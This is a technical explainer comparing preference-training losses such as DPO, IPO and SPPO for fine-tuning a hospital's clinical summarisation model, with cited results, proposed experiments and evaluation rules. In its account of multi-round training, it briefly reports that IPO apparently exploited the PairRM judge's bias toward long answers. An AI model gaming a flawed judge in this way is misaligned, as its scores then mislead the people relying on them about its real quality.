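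| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, win rates from the pair alone | 23.9 | 26.9 | 28.3 | 1,961 |
| SPPO, win rates from five outputs | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |

The paper's text reports a best IPO score of 25.45, which is higher than any IPO score in its results table, but SPPO scores higher than IPO whichever figure is correct. The absolute scores date from 2024 and are now only of historical interest.

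The first round is closest to the hospital's situation, because all the losses started from the same model and trained once on its outputs. In that round, after correcting for length, SPPO led DPO by one point when it used win rates from five outputs and by almost nothing when it used only the pair. Without the correction, the pair-only version led DPO 23.5 to 20.4 per cent, but its answers were about 13 per cent longer, and the judge tends to favour long answers.

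Most of SPPO's advantage appeared in the second and third rounds, when each model was training on answers it had generated. IPO's answers grew much longer over these rounds. IPO's final model beat SPPO's when PairRM was the judge but did far worse on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. SPPO may be less prone to exploiting a flawed judge over several rounds, but a team that trains once on fixed pairs would get little of this benefit.

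How DPO was implemented also made a large difference. The company Snorkel had published its own DPO model, trained for three rounds with the same starting model, prompts and preference model. It scored 26.4, about four points above Wu and colleagues' third-round DPO model and two below SPPO. On MT-Bench, Snorkel's model scored 7.58 out of 10 and SPPO's 7.59. SPPO had a clearer lead on the difficult requests of Arena-Hard, with 23.3 per cent against 20.7 per cent.

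SPPO also preserved the model's existing abilities better. The starting model solved 41.9 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems. After three rounds it solved 42.7 per cent with SPPO, 37.5 with IPO and 32.3 with DPO. Snorkel's DPO model solved 36.8 per cent, so SPPO's advantage over DPO doesn't depend on Wu and colleagues' version of DPO.

All these results describe newly generated answers, not the probabilities of the preferred outputs. They are good evidence for SPPO as a complete procedure, but weaker evidence for separate targets, which have little effect at the eta of 1,000 that Wu and colleagues used.

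### Equal tuning on fixed pairs

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested eight losses on fixed pairs in a single round of training. They tried at least six values of beta for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, which has 61,135 pairs, about 300 times as many as the hospital has.

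They divide losses into pairwise, which depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores, and pointwise, which treat each score separately. This is nearly the distinction between gap-only and decoupled losses, except that a score need not be a log-ratio. SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, and they compute an output's score from its average token probability, without a reference model. ASFT is pointwise and uses the same score as ORPO. Cal-DPO counts as pointwise even though it keeps DPO's gap term. SPPO would also be pointwise, but they didn't test it or KTO.

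The table shows the best length-corrected AlpacaEval score for each loss, in per cent.

| | Group | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 |

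On the 8B Llama model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. If the grouping didn't affect the scores, a split this clean would occur once in 70 times. The groups kept the same order when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best runs for each loss, so a few lucky runs don't explain the split. They found the same split with Mistral 7B, but on the 3B Llama model the groups were only half a point apart. No other pairwise loss beat DPO by more than 1.5 points on either Llama model.

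These results conflict with some earlier evidence for decoupling. Cal-DPO beat DPO in Xiao and colleagues' own experiments, but here, after equal tuning, it finished 3.6 points behind DPO on the 8B model. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Guo, Li and Chen found that NCA scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval but well above it on IFEval's formatting instructions. An advantage for gap-only losses on AlpacaEval may therefore not extend to tasks with stricter requirements.

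The advantage also disappeared on summarisation, the hospital's task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 73,396 pairs of TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4o compare 500 of each model's summaries with those in a validation set. DPO won 91.2 per cent of the comparisons, IPO 91.4, Cal-DPO 91.4, NCA 91.8 and APO-zero 92.6. Only ASFT was noticeably lower, at 87.2. The texts were Reddit posts, which are much easier to summarise than medical records.

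Comparing different losses can't isolate the effect of pairwise or pointwise grouping, because the losses differ in other ways. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore took two scores from other work and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss of the same general form. One score came from AlphaPO, a loss by Gupta and colleagues. The other, forward KL, depends on the ratio of the reference model's probability to the trained model's. Gorbatovski's team trained Qwen2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of mathematical solutions and averaged the results over six tests.

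| | Pairwise (per cent correct) | Pointwise (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO score, 7B model | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL score, 7B model | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| AlphaPO score, 14B model | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL score, 14B model | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The differences on the 7B model are no larger than the variation between random seeds, but those on the 14B model are larger, particularly for AlphaPO. The 14B results are the best evidence in the study that separate terms can themselves reduce performance, because both sides of each comparison use the same score. The comparisons also avoid the biases of a model judge, since the mathematical answers are either right or wrong.

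### The targets that tuning selected

Of the losses tested, Cal-DPO is the closest to SPPO, but it performed best with targets much too far away to protect a trusted output. On the 8B model the best beta was 0.0003, which puts the targets about 1,667 nats above and below the starting point. An output would have to move 167 nats before the loss's push on it changed by a tenth. The largest beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for Cal-DPO on the Llama models was 0.003, which still puts the targets 167 nats away, so the Llama results don't show how Cal-DPO performs with targets of 5 or 10 nats.

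The mathematics experiments did include such targets. With the Qwen models, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried betas for Cal-DPO of up to 0.1, which corresponds to 5 nats, but got the best results with 0.0003 on the 7B model and 0.00001 on the 14B model. With about 53,000 pairs and a benchmark that rewards correct answers, keeping the outputs near their starting probabilities apparently did more harm than good. The hospital, by contrast, has reason to choose a moderate beta, because it has too few pairs to justify large changes and many of its labels may be wrong.

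One of the study's experiments reduced the supervised fine-tuning data to as few as 2,079 examples but kept the number of preference pairs the same, so it doesn't test sparse preference supervision.

### Why separate terms might reduce performance

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by what each loss does to the average score of a prompt's outputs. A pairwise loss pushes the two outputs apart with equal force, so it doesn't directly push the average up or down, whereas a pointwise loss usually does. They argue that a model with limited capacity then uses some of it to adjust averages, which doesn't help it rank the outputs.

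They tested this by training a very small neural network to rank pairs of numbers. In one version of the data, they added the same amount to both numbers for half of the prompts, which raised the average without changing the order. Pointwise training removed more of this shared amount from the network's scores than pairwise training did. With three hidden units, the network trained pointwise also ranked the numbers less accurately. The difference in accuracy vanished with more than four hidden units, and without the added amount there was no difference at any size.

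SPPO's adjustment to the average log-probability of the two outputs has been described as a drawback, but it also protects them, because it raises the average after both have become less likely. DPO and IPO do not constrain this average, which saves capacity but allows a clinician's summary to become less likely along with the output it is paired with.

The disadvantage may be small with a few hundred pairs. Under this explanation, the losses should differ only when the task uses up the model's capacity, and 200 pairs are unlikely to do that in a model with billions of parameters. But the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from the toy network and from measurements on the trained models, which were clear for the 8B model and mixed for the 3B one. The evidence also concerns how well a model ranks outputs, whereas the hospital cares more about what its model writes.

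### Sparse data and pointwise losses in MPPO

In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also found that pairwise training worked better than pointwise training on "sparse" data, by which they mean that each prompt has several answers that don't densely cover the possible ones. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, had 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 had rated every answer from 1 to 10.

Xie and colleagues' pointwise loss gives every output its own target, but the target is for the output's average token probability, not for its change from a reference model. They divide GPT-4's rating by 10 and train the average probability towards the result, which can make mediocre answers more likely. If the typical token of an answer rated 5 has a probability of 0.45, as in the hospital's summaries, training raises it towards 0.5. Xie and colleagues saw all the answers become more likely together,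 and the trained model scored below its starting point on MT-Bench. SPPO wouldn't train all the answers to become more likely, because an output that loses most of its comparisons has a negative target whatever its starting probability.

The comparison of published losses is more relevant. With Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, DPO scored 15.9 per cent and KTO 12.8. The gap-only SimPO scored 23.4, but ORPO, whose published form adds a supervised term to a pairwise comparison, scored 10.7. The best version of MPPO, which compares the top answer with all the others at once, scored 21.6. The differences among the pairwise losses were much larger than the difference between DPO and KTO, so this experiment provides little evidence about decoupling.

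### Expert speech as the preferred output

The comparison whose pairs most resemble the hospital's type A pairs comes from speech synthesis. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained text-to-speech models that predict sequences of speech tokens. For each text, the preferred output was a human recording or the speech of a stronger system, and the dispreferred output was the model's own attempt. These pairs are hypothesis-built because nobody listened to the two outputs and chose between them. The study compares losses and training procedures but does not vary the number of pairs.

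Vu and colleagues ran DPO, WPO, APO-zero and NCA on CosyVoice, a model with 300 million parameters, using human recordings. They trained with each loss for two passes through the data and tried two values of beta. WPO is a version of DPO that weights each pair based on its probability under the current model. The table shows the word error rate of the generated speech, where lower is better, and what happened to the expert recordings at a beta of 0.1. The untrained model's error rate was 3.87 per cent.

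| | Error rate, beta 0.1 | Error rate, beta 0.01 | Change in the experts' log-probability (nats per token) | Expert recordings that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59 | 29.78 | −0.348 | 0% |
| WPO | 4.81 | 25.57 | −0.295 | 0% |
| APO-zero | 3.67 to 3.77 | 3.77 | +0.083 | 99.8% |
| NCA | 3.67 to 3.77 | 3.67 to 3.77 | +0.033 | 96.0% |

Vu and colleagues found that DPO made the typical token of an expert recording about 29 per cent less likely, and none of the recordings they measured became more likely. APO-zero made the typical token about 9 per cent more likely. The gap-only losses also made the speech slightly harder to understand at the larger beta and far harder at the smaller one, whereas the decoupled losses made it slightly clearer.

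Penalising the model's own attempts doesn't explain the rise in errors. All four losses made nearly all of those attempts less likely. At a beta of 0.01, APO-zero lowered their log-probability by 9.2 nats per token, more than WPO's 8.4, yet the error rate stayed at 3.77 per cent with APO-zero and rose above 25 per cent with WPO.

These results suggest that a loss has a practical advantage if it tolerates a poorly chosen beta, which a comparison would hide if it tuned every loss equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best beta for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, well below the value that ruined the speech model, so a beta that is safe for DPO in one project may be harmful in another. They found it by training many versions and scoring each on hundreds of prompts. A hospital with 200 pairs and a few hours of clinicians' time can't do that, so it would benefit from a more tolerant loss. Vu and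 colleagues caution that testing two values of beta doesn't establish a stable range for any loss, and that the same beta doesn't give different losses the same strength.

The study shows less about how much a model can learn from a decoupled loss. APO-zero and NCA reduced the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, with no test of statistical significance. The reduction may have been small partly because the target recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when they were converted to the model's own speech tokens. The runs also didn't include IPO or SPPO, so they can't show whether a finite target for the gap would have been enough to prevent DPO's failure.

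Across their wider set of experiments, Vu and colleagues found that the expert speech sometimes became more likely while the model's speech became less intelligible, and sometimes the reverse happened. The log-ratio of a trusted output is therefore only a warning sign.

They also tried changing the pairs instead of the loss. In the first phase, the preferred output began with part of the expert's recording and continued with the model's own speech. In the second, they paired the full recordings with fresh attempts by the model. This recovered some of the quality lost in ordinary training but didn't consistently improve on the untrained model. The hospital could try the same with summaries that open with a clinician's sentences, though someone would have to check the model's continuations for errors.

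### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compared DPO with SPPO on a few hundred fixed pairs. The case for SPPO in that setting rests on the algebra and on evidence from related settings, mainly the speech study and the log-ratios that Xiao and colleagues measured under Cal-DPO. A direct test would need fairly little compute, because a run on 200 pairs takes only minutes or hours.

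Comparing only DPO and SPPO wouldn't be enough, since they differ both in decoupling and in having a finite target. The experiment should use one formula that covers IPO and SPPO:

loss = 1/2 × (a − b − 1)² + m/2 × (a + b − s)²

Here m is the strength of the term that decoupling adds, and s is the sum of the two targets.

| | m | s | Target for the preferred output | Target for the dispreferred output |
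|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0 | none | none | none |
| SPPO, hard label | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| SPPO, dispreferred output held in place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three versions aim for a gap of 1, so any difference between them must come from the second term. An intermediate value of m, such as 0.3, would show whether a weaker term gives weaker protection. The comparison should also include ordinary DPO. It should include supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs too, because those texts alone might produce the improvement. Every method should be tuned over the same number of learning rates.

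The pairs should include both sound and harmful rules. In the hospital example, the experimenters could build two collections by editing clinicians' summaries, adding a relevant fact from the record in one and removing the medication doses in the other. The label would favour the edited version in both, so the trusted summary would be the dispreferred output. Removing doses is plainly bad, so the experimenters could use the second collection to measure how much of the clinicians' practice survives training on a false conjecture. A third collection would use type A pairs.

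A single set of 200 pairs could be unusually easy or hard, so the experimenters should draw ten sets from each collection and train every method on the same ten. They should use a beta of 0.1 for the main test and repeat it with 0.001. At 0.001, IPO and hard-label SPPO should behave almost identically until the log-ratios reach tens of nats. If SPPO is far ahead before that point, the cause must be something other than its targets, such as a fault in the code.

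The main measurement would be the average log-ratio of clinicians' summaries for records outside the training data. Summaries from the training pairs are a weaker test because SPPO's loss acts on them directly. The experimenters should also track the log-ratio of the model's original drafts. They should compare the methods at the end of training and again at the point where each has reached the same gap on unseen pairs. Without the second comparison, a method could look safe simply because it had learned less.

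Clinicians would then compare new summaries from the IPO and SPPO models without knowing which was which. If they truly prefer one method's summaries 60 per cent of the time, about 200 comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference, and would take 17 to 33 hours at 5 to 10 minutes each. A preference of 70 per cent would need about 50 comparisons.

If the two methods were equally good, SPPO would leave the clinicians' summaries with a higher probability than IPO would in nine or more of the ten sets only about 1 per cent of the time. That result would therefore be strong evidence that separate targets protect trusted outputs. If IPO protected the summaries just as well, its finite target would be enough and the team could use the simpler loss. If SPPO protected the summaries but clinicians preferred what the IPO model wrote, the drawback that Gorbatovski and colleagues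 found with 61,000 pairs would probably apply with 200 pairs too.

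## Running and judging a small training run

The hospital team should begin by keeping separate logs and results for its 100 type A pairs and its 100 type B pairs, because the clinician's summary has a different role in each type. In an average over the whole dataset, a rise in one type could hide a fall in the other.

### Holding out records

The team then sets aside 20 pairs of each type for evaluation and trains on the other 160. It should hold out whole records, not individual pairs. This matters once a record has more than one pair, as when the team pairs a clinician's summary with several drafts. Feng and Yang built 325 pairs from 65 prompts this way. If they had held out a random fifth of those pairs, nearly every held-out pair would have shared its prompt and preferred output with a training pair, and a model could have ranked it correctly from memory.

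Records of the same patient also belong on the same side of the train-test split. Yuan found no test prompt word for word in the training data, but at least 81 of the 160 test items on extracting details from company filings covered the same company and section as a training pair. Accuracy on this task barely changed during training, and Yuan cautions that familiarity may partly explain this.

With the split fixed, the team runs the gradient check described earlier, chooses a loss, and sets its targets and eta.

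### Library defaults

The team doesn't have to program most of the losses. *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, lists DPO, IPO, NCA, APO-zero, robust DPO and SPPO, among others. It doesn't list DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift or PRO.

Beta matters most because the same value has different effects in different losses. TRL's default is 0.1, but Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which collects settings for reproducing published experiments, gives 0.001 for SPPO. Copying that value sets the distant targets that, as explained earlier, barely protect a trusted output.

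For IPO, TRL averages the log-ratios over tokens and sets the target gap to 1/(2 × beta). At the default beta, that is 5 nats per token, or 750 nats for a 150-token summary, whereas SPPO's target gap is 10 nats for the whole summary. IPO would need a beta of 7.5 to match SPPO's target gap, so a team that ran both losses at the default would be comparing very different strengths of training.

It is safer for the team to write both losses itself. It needs some custom code anyway, because TRL's SPPO always uses hard labels and can't set a different target for a clinician's summary. Hugging Face advises subclassing the trainer and overriding its `compute_loss` method, which leaves the data handling and logging unchanged.

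The label_smoothing setting holds the assumed error rate for both cDPO and robust DPO, but the same value weakens the push on each pair under cDPO and strengthens it under robust DPO. The weight of a supervised term added to DPO has no standard value, and the published settings that Hugging Face lists include weights of 0.005 and 1.

The remaining defaults suit large datasets better than small ones.

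| Setting | Default | Consequence for 160 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and batch size | 3 passes, batches of 8 | 60 steps in all |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, falling steadily to zero | The model may hardly change |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens for prompt and output together, keeping the end | A long medical record loses its beginning |
| Evaluation during training | none | No log-ratios for held-out records |
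| Saving | every 500 steps | No checkpoints from the middle of the run |

The learning rate needs particular care with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Yuan's LoRA runs used a constant rate 50 times as high for 180 steps. If neither a nor b moves, the team should raise the learning rate before drawing conclusions about the loss.

These defaults come from a manual written before version 0.29, and the library has since reached version 1.10.0. The team should print the full configuration of every run and keep it with the results.

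### Seeds, stopping and logging

The random seed affects the order of the pairs and the starting values of any added weights. In Yuan's eight runs, which shared their data and starting model, accuracy at sorting requests began at 93.75 per cent and ended between 48.75 and 76.88. With only one run, the measured drop could have been as small as 17 points or as large as 45. With that much variation, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 4 points, and the average of eight about 3. The hospital's runs take minutes, so it can use at least three seeds for each method.

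The team should use a pilot run with one seed to choose the number of steps, then keep that number fixed. For SPPO, the run must be long enough for *a* to recover from its initial dip. Yuan stopped every run at 180 steps and wrote down beforehand how to interpret each possible result. Because of those rules, Yuan later had to drop the hoped-for headline that all three tasks would survive training. Choosing the best checkpoint on the 40 held-out records and then reporting its score on the same records would make any method look better than it is.

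The team could also set an emergency rule to abandon a run if, after the first 20 steps, the held-out clinicians' summaries have lost more than 3 nats of log-probability on average. In the linear model, SPPO's normal dip was 0.2 nats at a beta of 0.1.

TRL already records a and b separately, as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". Dividing them by beta gives values in nats, so runs with different betas can be compared. The recorded values are averages over only the current batch, so the team should also recompute the log-ratios of all its pairs every ten steps, separately for each type of pair.

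The reference model and the trained model should be measured at the same numerical precision, and the sensible choice is the precision at which the hospital will run the model. Yuan trained with weights compressed to 4 bits and found an average gap of 7.12 on the training pairs. With the same added weights on an uncompressed copy of the model, the average gap was 2.95.

### Four patterns with the same gap

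The next table shows made-up averages for type A pairs at a beta of 0.1.

| | a | b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output up, dispreferred output down | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both down | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Both up | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Preferred output flat, dispreferred output down | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Hugging Face tells users that a rising gap indicates an improving model. By that standard, all four runs are equally successful. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert warns against reading the gap alone. He cites a DPO run with Olmo 1B in which the gap widened while the preferred output's log-probability could still drift down.

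**a goes up and b goes down.** This is the intended result in a type A pair. The team should check that clinicians' summaries for held-out records have also become more likely. If only the training summaries have, the model is memorising them, and the remedy is a shorter run or a larger beta. Feng and Yang saw an extreme case of this in supervised training. After 40 passes through 2,830 examples, the loss was 0.033 on those examples and 0.770 on new ones. In a type B pair, this pattern means the clinician's summary is becoming less likely, so the team should first check the target it set.

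**Both fall while the gap grows.** Under SPPO this may be the initial dip, and a longer pilot run will show whether a turns upwards. If it doesn't, the two outputs probably share too much of their gradient. The team can repeat the gradient check at the current checkpoint and see whether the model's original drafts are becoming more likely. Under DPO, the team can use one of the losses that pull the preferred output back up. Under SPPO it can lower eta, and in type A pairs it can also replace drafts that closely resemble the clinician's summary. A small fall is normal if the team fine-tuned the reference model on these summaries.

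**Both responses becoming more likely** is the intended result in type B pairs if both targets are positive. In type A pairs, it suggests that the model is learning what the clinician's summary and the draft share, such as headings and sentence order, or that a supervised term is too strong. To check, the team can copy some held-out clinicians' summaries, change one date or dose in each, and track the copies too.

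Yuan ran a similar check on the extraction task. Training lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.10 to 0.23 nats per token, depending on the seed, and that of well-formed wrong answers by 0.34 to 0.47. Correct answers therefore became more likely relative to wrong ones, although both became less likely overall. If the log-probability of the hospital's damaged copies rises as much as that of the originals, the model is learning the clinicians' style but not their accuracy. Using dispreferred drafts with identifiable errors, or weakening the supervised term, should help. The comparison should use log-ratios for the whole text, because one wrong dose barely changes the per-token average.

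**a flat and b down.** Yuan's runs followed this pattern. A supervised term can hold the preferred output in place while the loss suppresses the dispreferred one, especially if the two are easy to tell apart. The team should test several checkpoints on abilities that the pairs don't cover. Yuan's model had lost 8.6 percentage points of accuracy at sorting requests by step 20, when the gap was only 0.75. Accuracy was lowest, at 58.7 per cent, when the gap was about 3, and then recovered slightly to 63.6 per cent. At that low point, 19.6 per cent of answers were outside the five permitted labels, mostly because the model had invented new ones. This fell to 10.6 per cent by the end.

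Possible remedies are setting a finite target for the dispreferred output, training for fewer steps, and adding examples of the damaged task. The evidence for adding examples is mixed. Yuan's training data had 171 pairs about tool calls and none about extraction, yet accuracy fell more on tool calls than on extraction.

### Trusted outputs and fresh samples

At every checkpoint, the team should record the log-ratios of the clinicians' summaries and of the model's original drafts for all 40 held-out records, whatever their labels. As in the speech experiments, these numbers are only a warning sign. Yuan measured both the log-probability of correct answers and the model's accuracy.

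| Task | Change in log-probability of correct answers (nats per token) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Writing tool calls | −1.04 | −3.5 |
| Sorting requests | −1.47 | −30.2 |

Log-probability fell only 1.4 times as much for sorting as for tool calls, but accuracy fell more than eight times as much. A model that always writes its most likely token still answers correctly when the right token loses probability, as long as that token remains the most likely. The comparison is rough because Yuan measured log-probabilities on the uncompressed model and accuracy on the compressed one.

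Someone therefore has to read new summaries alongside the records, and twenty from each seed would be a reasonable start. The reader should note missing medication changes, wrong dates, and any doubt that the record doesn't support, since a model trained on type B pairs may hedge about confirmed diagnoses. Sampling also adds variation, so Feng and Yang generated text 20 times from each checkpoint, with a different sampling seed each time, before judging whether a gain was real.

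Automatic scores need the same attention. Midway through Yuan's runs, a scorer that required an exact match measured extraction accuracy at 61.6 per cent. The model had started writing "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse, and accuracy was 98.8 per cent once the scorer accepted both. A test of billing codes could also mark correct answers wrong because of their format.

### Controls that separate the loss from the data

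Lambert says the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Feng and Yang's experiments on recognising paraphrases are consistent with this. Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.87 to 90.05 per cent, whereas doing both stages with LoRA instead of training all the weights gave only 88.48. They ran each setting once, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. A fair comparison of losses therefore needs the same starting model, trainable weights and records throughout, and equal effort in tuning the learning rate for each loss.

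Supervised fine-tuning on only the clinicians' trusted summaries shows how much they help without preference pairs. If SPPO does no better, the team should use supervised fine-tuning because it is simpler.

Another control keeps the loss but shuffles the labels by swapping the two targets in a random half of the pairs of each type. Under hard-label SPPO, the average target for every output is then zero. The model can still memorise the swapped pairs, so their gap may grow during training. That growth shows how much of the real run's training gap could come from memorisation. On held-out records, the model trained on the real labels should do clearly better than the one trained on shuffled labels. If it doesn't, it has learned nothing from the real labels that carries over to new records.

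Running IPO beside SPPO, as in the experiment proposed earlier, isolates the effect of SPPO's second term, which constrains the sum of a and b. The two losses must have the same target gap, so if the team has set targets of 1/2 and 0 for the outputs of a type B pair, IPO's target gap is 1/2, not 1.

### How many judgements are enough

In the final test, clinicians choose between two models' summaries of the same new record without knowing which model wrote which. These records don't need existing pairs or trusted summaries, so the hospital can take them from its archive. The next table gives the 95 per cent margin of error for a win rate near one half, and the time needed at 5 to 10 minutes per comparison.

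| Judged records | Margin of error (percentage points) | Clinicians' time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 | 3 to 7 |
| 100 | ±10 | 8 to 17 |
| 200 | ±7 | 17 to 33 |
| 780 | ±3.5 | 65 to 130 |

A result of 56 wins in 100 comparisons is compatible with a true win rate from 46 to 66 per cent. If clinicians prefer one model 55 per cent of the time, 100 comparisons will detect that preference less than one time in five. Distinguishing 55 from 50 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 780 comparisons.

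Five samples from one record provide less evidence than one sample from each of five records, because the same difficulties recur. In Yuan's tool-call test, the eight runs together lost 45 answers, but these came from only 17 test items, and five of those items accounted for 28 of the losses. Judging one summary per model for each of many records is better, with the records divided among the seeds so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

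A small test can easily miss real damage, so the team can't conclude from the lack of a significant difference that training hasn't damaged another ability. Yuan counted an ability as preserved only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Tool calls lost 3.5 points on average but didn't meet this criterion, because the interval that allowed for differences between test items extended to a loss of 5.3 points.

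### A decision for the 200 pairs

Suppose that, in blind comparisons before training, clinicians prefer the original summary to the model's draft in 24 of 30 records and the edited version to the original in 15 of 20. The conjecture has passed the threshold of 12 set earlier, so the type B pairs are worth trying. The team uses a beta of 0.1 and these targets:

| | Target | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's summary, in both types | 0.3 | +3 |
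| Model's draft, in type A | −0.5 | −5 |
| Edited summary, in type B | 0.8 | +8 |

The target of 0.3 comes from the 24 wins in 30. The team sets the edited summary's target 5 nats higher because the model would learn the hypothesis too weakly from the small difference that win rates imply.

One SPPO setup trains on all 160 pairs. A second leaves out the type B pairs but keeps their 80 trusted original summaries as single outputs with a target of 0.3, so the two setups differ only in whether they include the edited versions. The controls are supervised fine-tuning, IPO and shuffled labels. Running each of the five setups with three seeds makes 15 runs.

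Before training, the team writes down its rule for keeping the type B pairs. They stay only if the held-out clinicians' summaries are at least as likely under the model after training as before, accuracy on billing codes passes the 5-point test, and clinicians prefer the model trained on all pairs in at least 60 of 100 records. If the two models are equally good, the last condition will be met by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If clinicians truly prefer the model trained on all pairs 65 per cent of the time, the model will meet this condition nearly nine times in ten. A team with only a few hours of clinicians' time could have them judge 40 records and require 26 wins, which would detect a true preference of 70 per cent about four times in five.

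Suppose both SPPO models pass the billing test, the run with shuffled labels shows no gain on held-out records, and the other results are as follows. The log-ratios are averages over held-out records, in nats.

| | Clinicians' summaries | Copies with one error | Original drafts | Wins against SPPO without type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +5 | +4.5 | +1 | 38 of 100 |
| SPPO without type B | +3 | +0.5 | −4 | |
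| SPPO, all pairs | +2.5 | 0 | −4 | 54 of 100 |
| IPO, all pairs | −2 | −5 | −9 | not judged |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the clinicians' summaries the highest probability, but it raised the probability of the damaged copies almost as much, and clinicians liked its summaries less. IPO lowered the probability of the clinicians' summaries on the same data, so SPPO's second term kept that probability from falling here. The type B pairs did no visible harm, but 54 wins is short of 60, so the team leaves them out.

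The result doesn't refute the conjecture, because the true win rate could be as high as 64 per cent and the rule will usually reject a benefit of a few points. The team accepts that risk because the type A pairs correct known errors, whereas a mistaken type B rule would add needless doubt to every new summary. The team can still ask for stated uncertainty in the model's prompt, and that instruction is easy to remove if clinicians dislike its effect.
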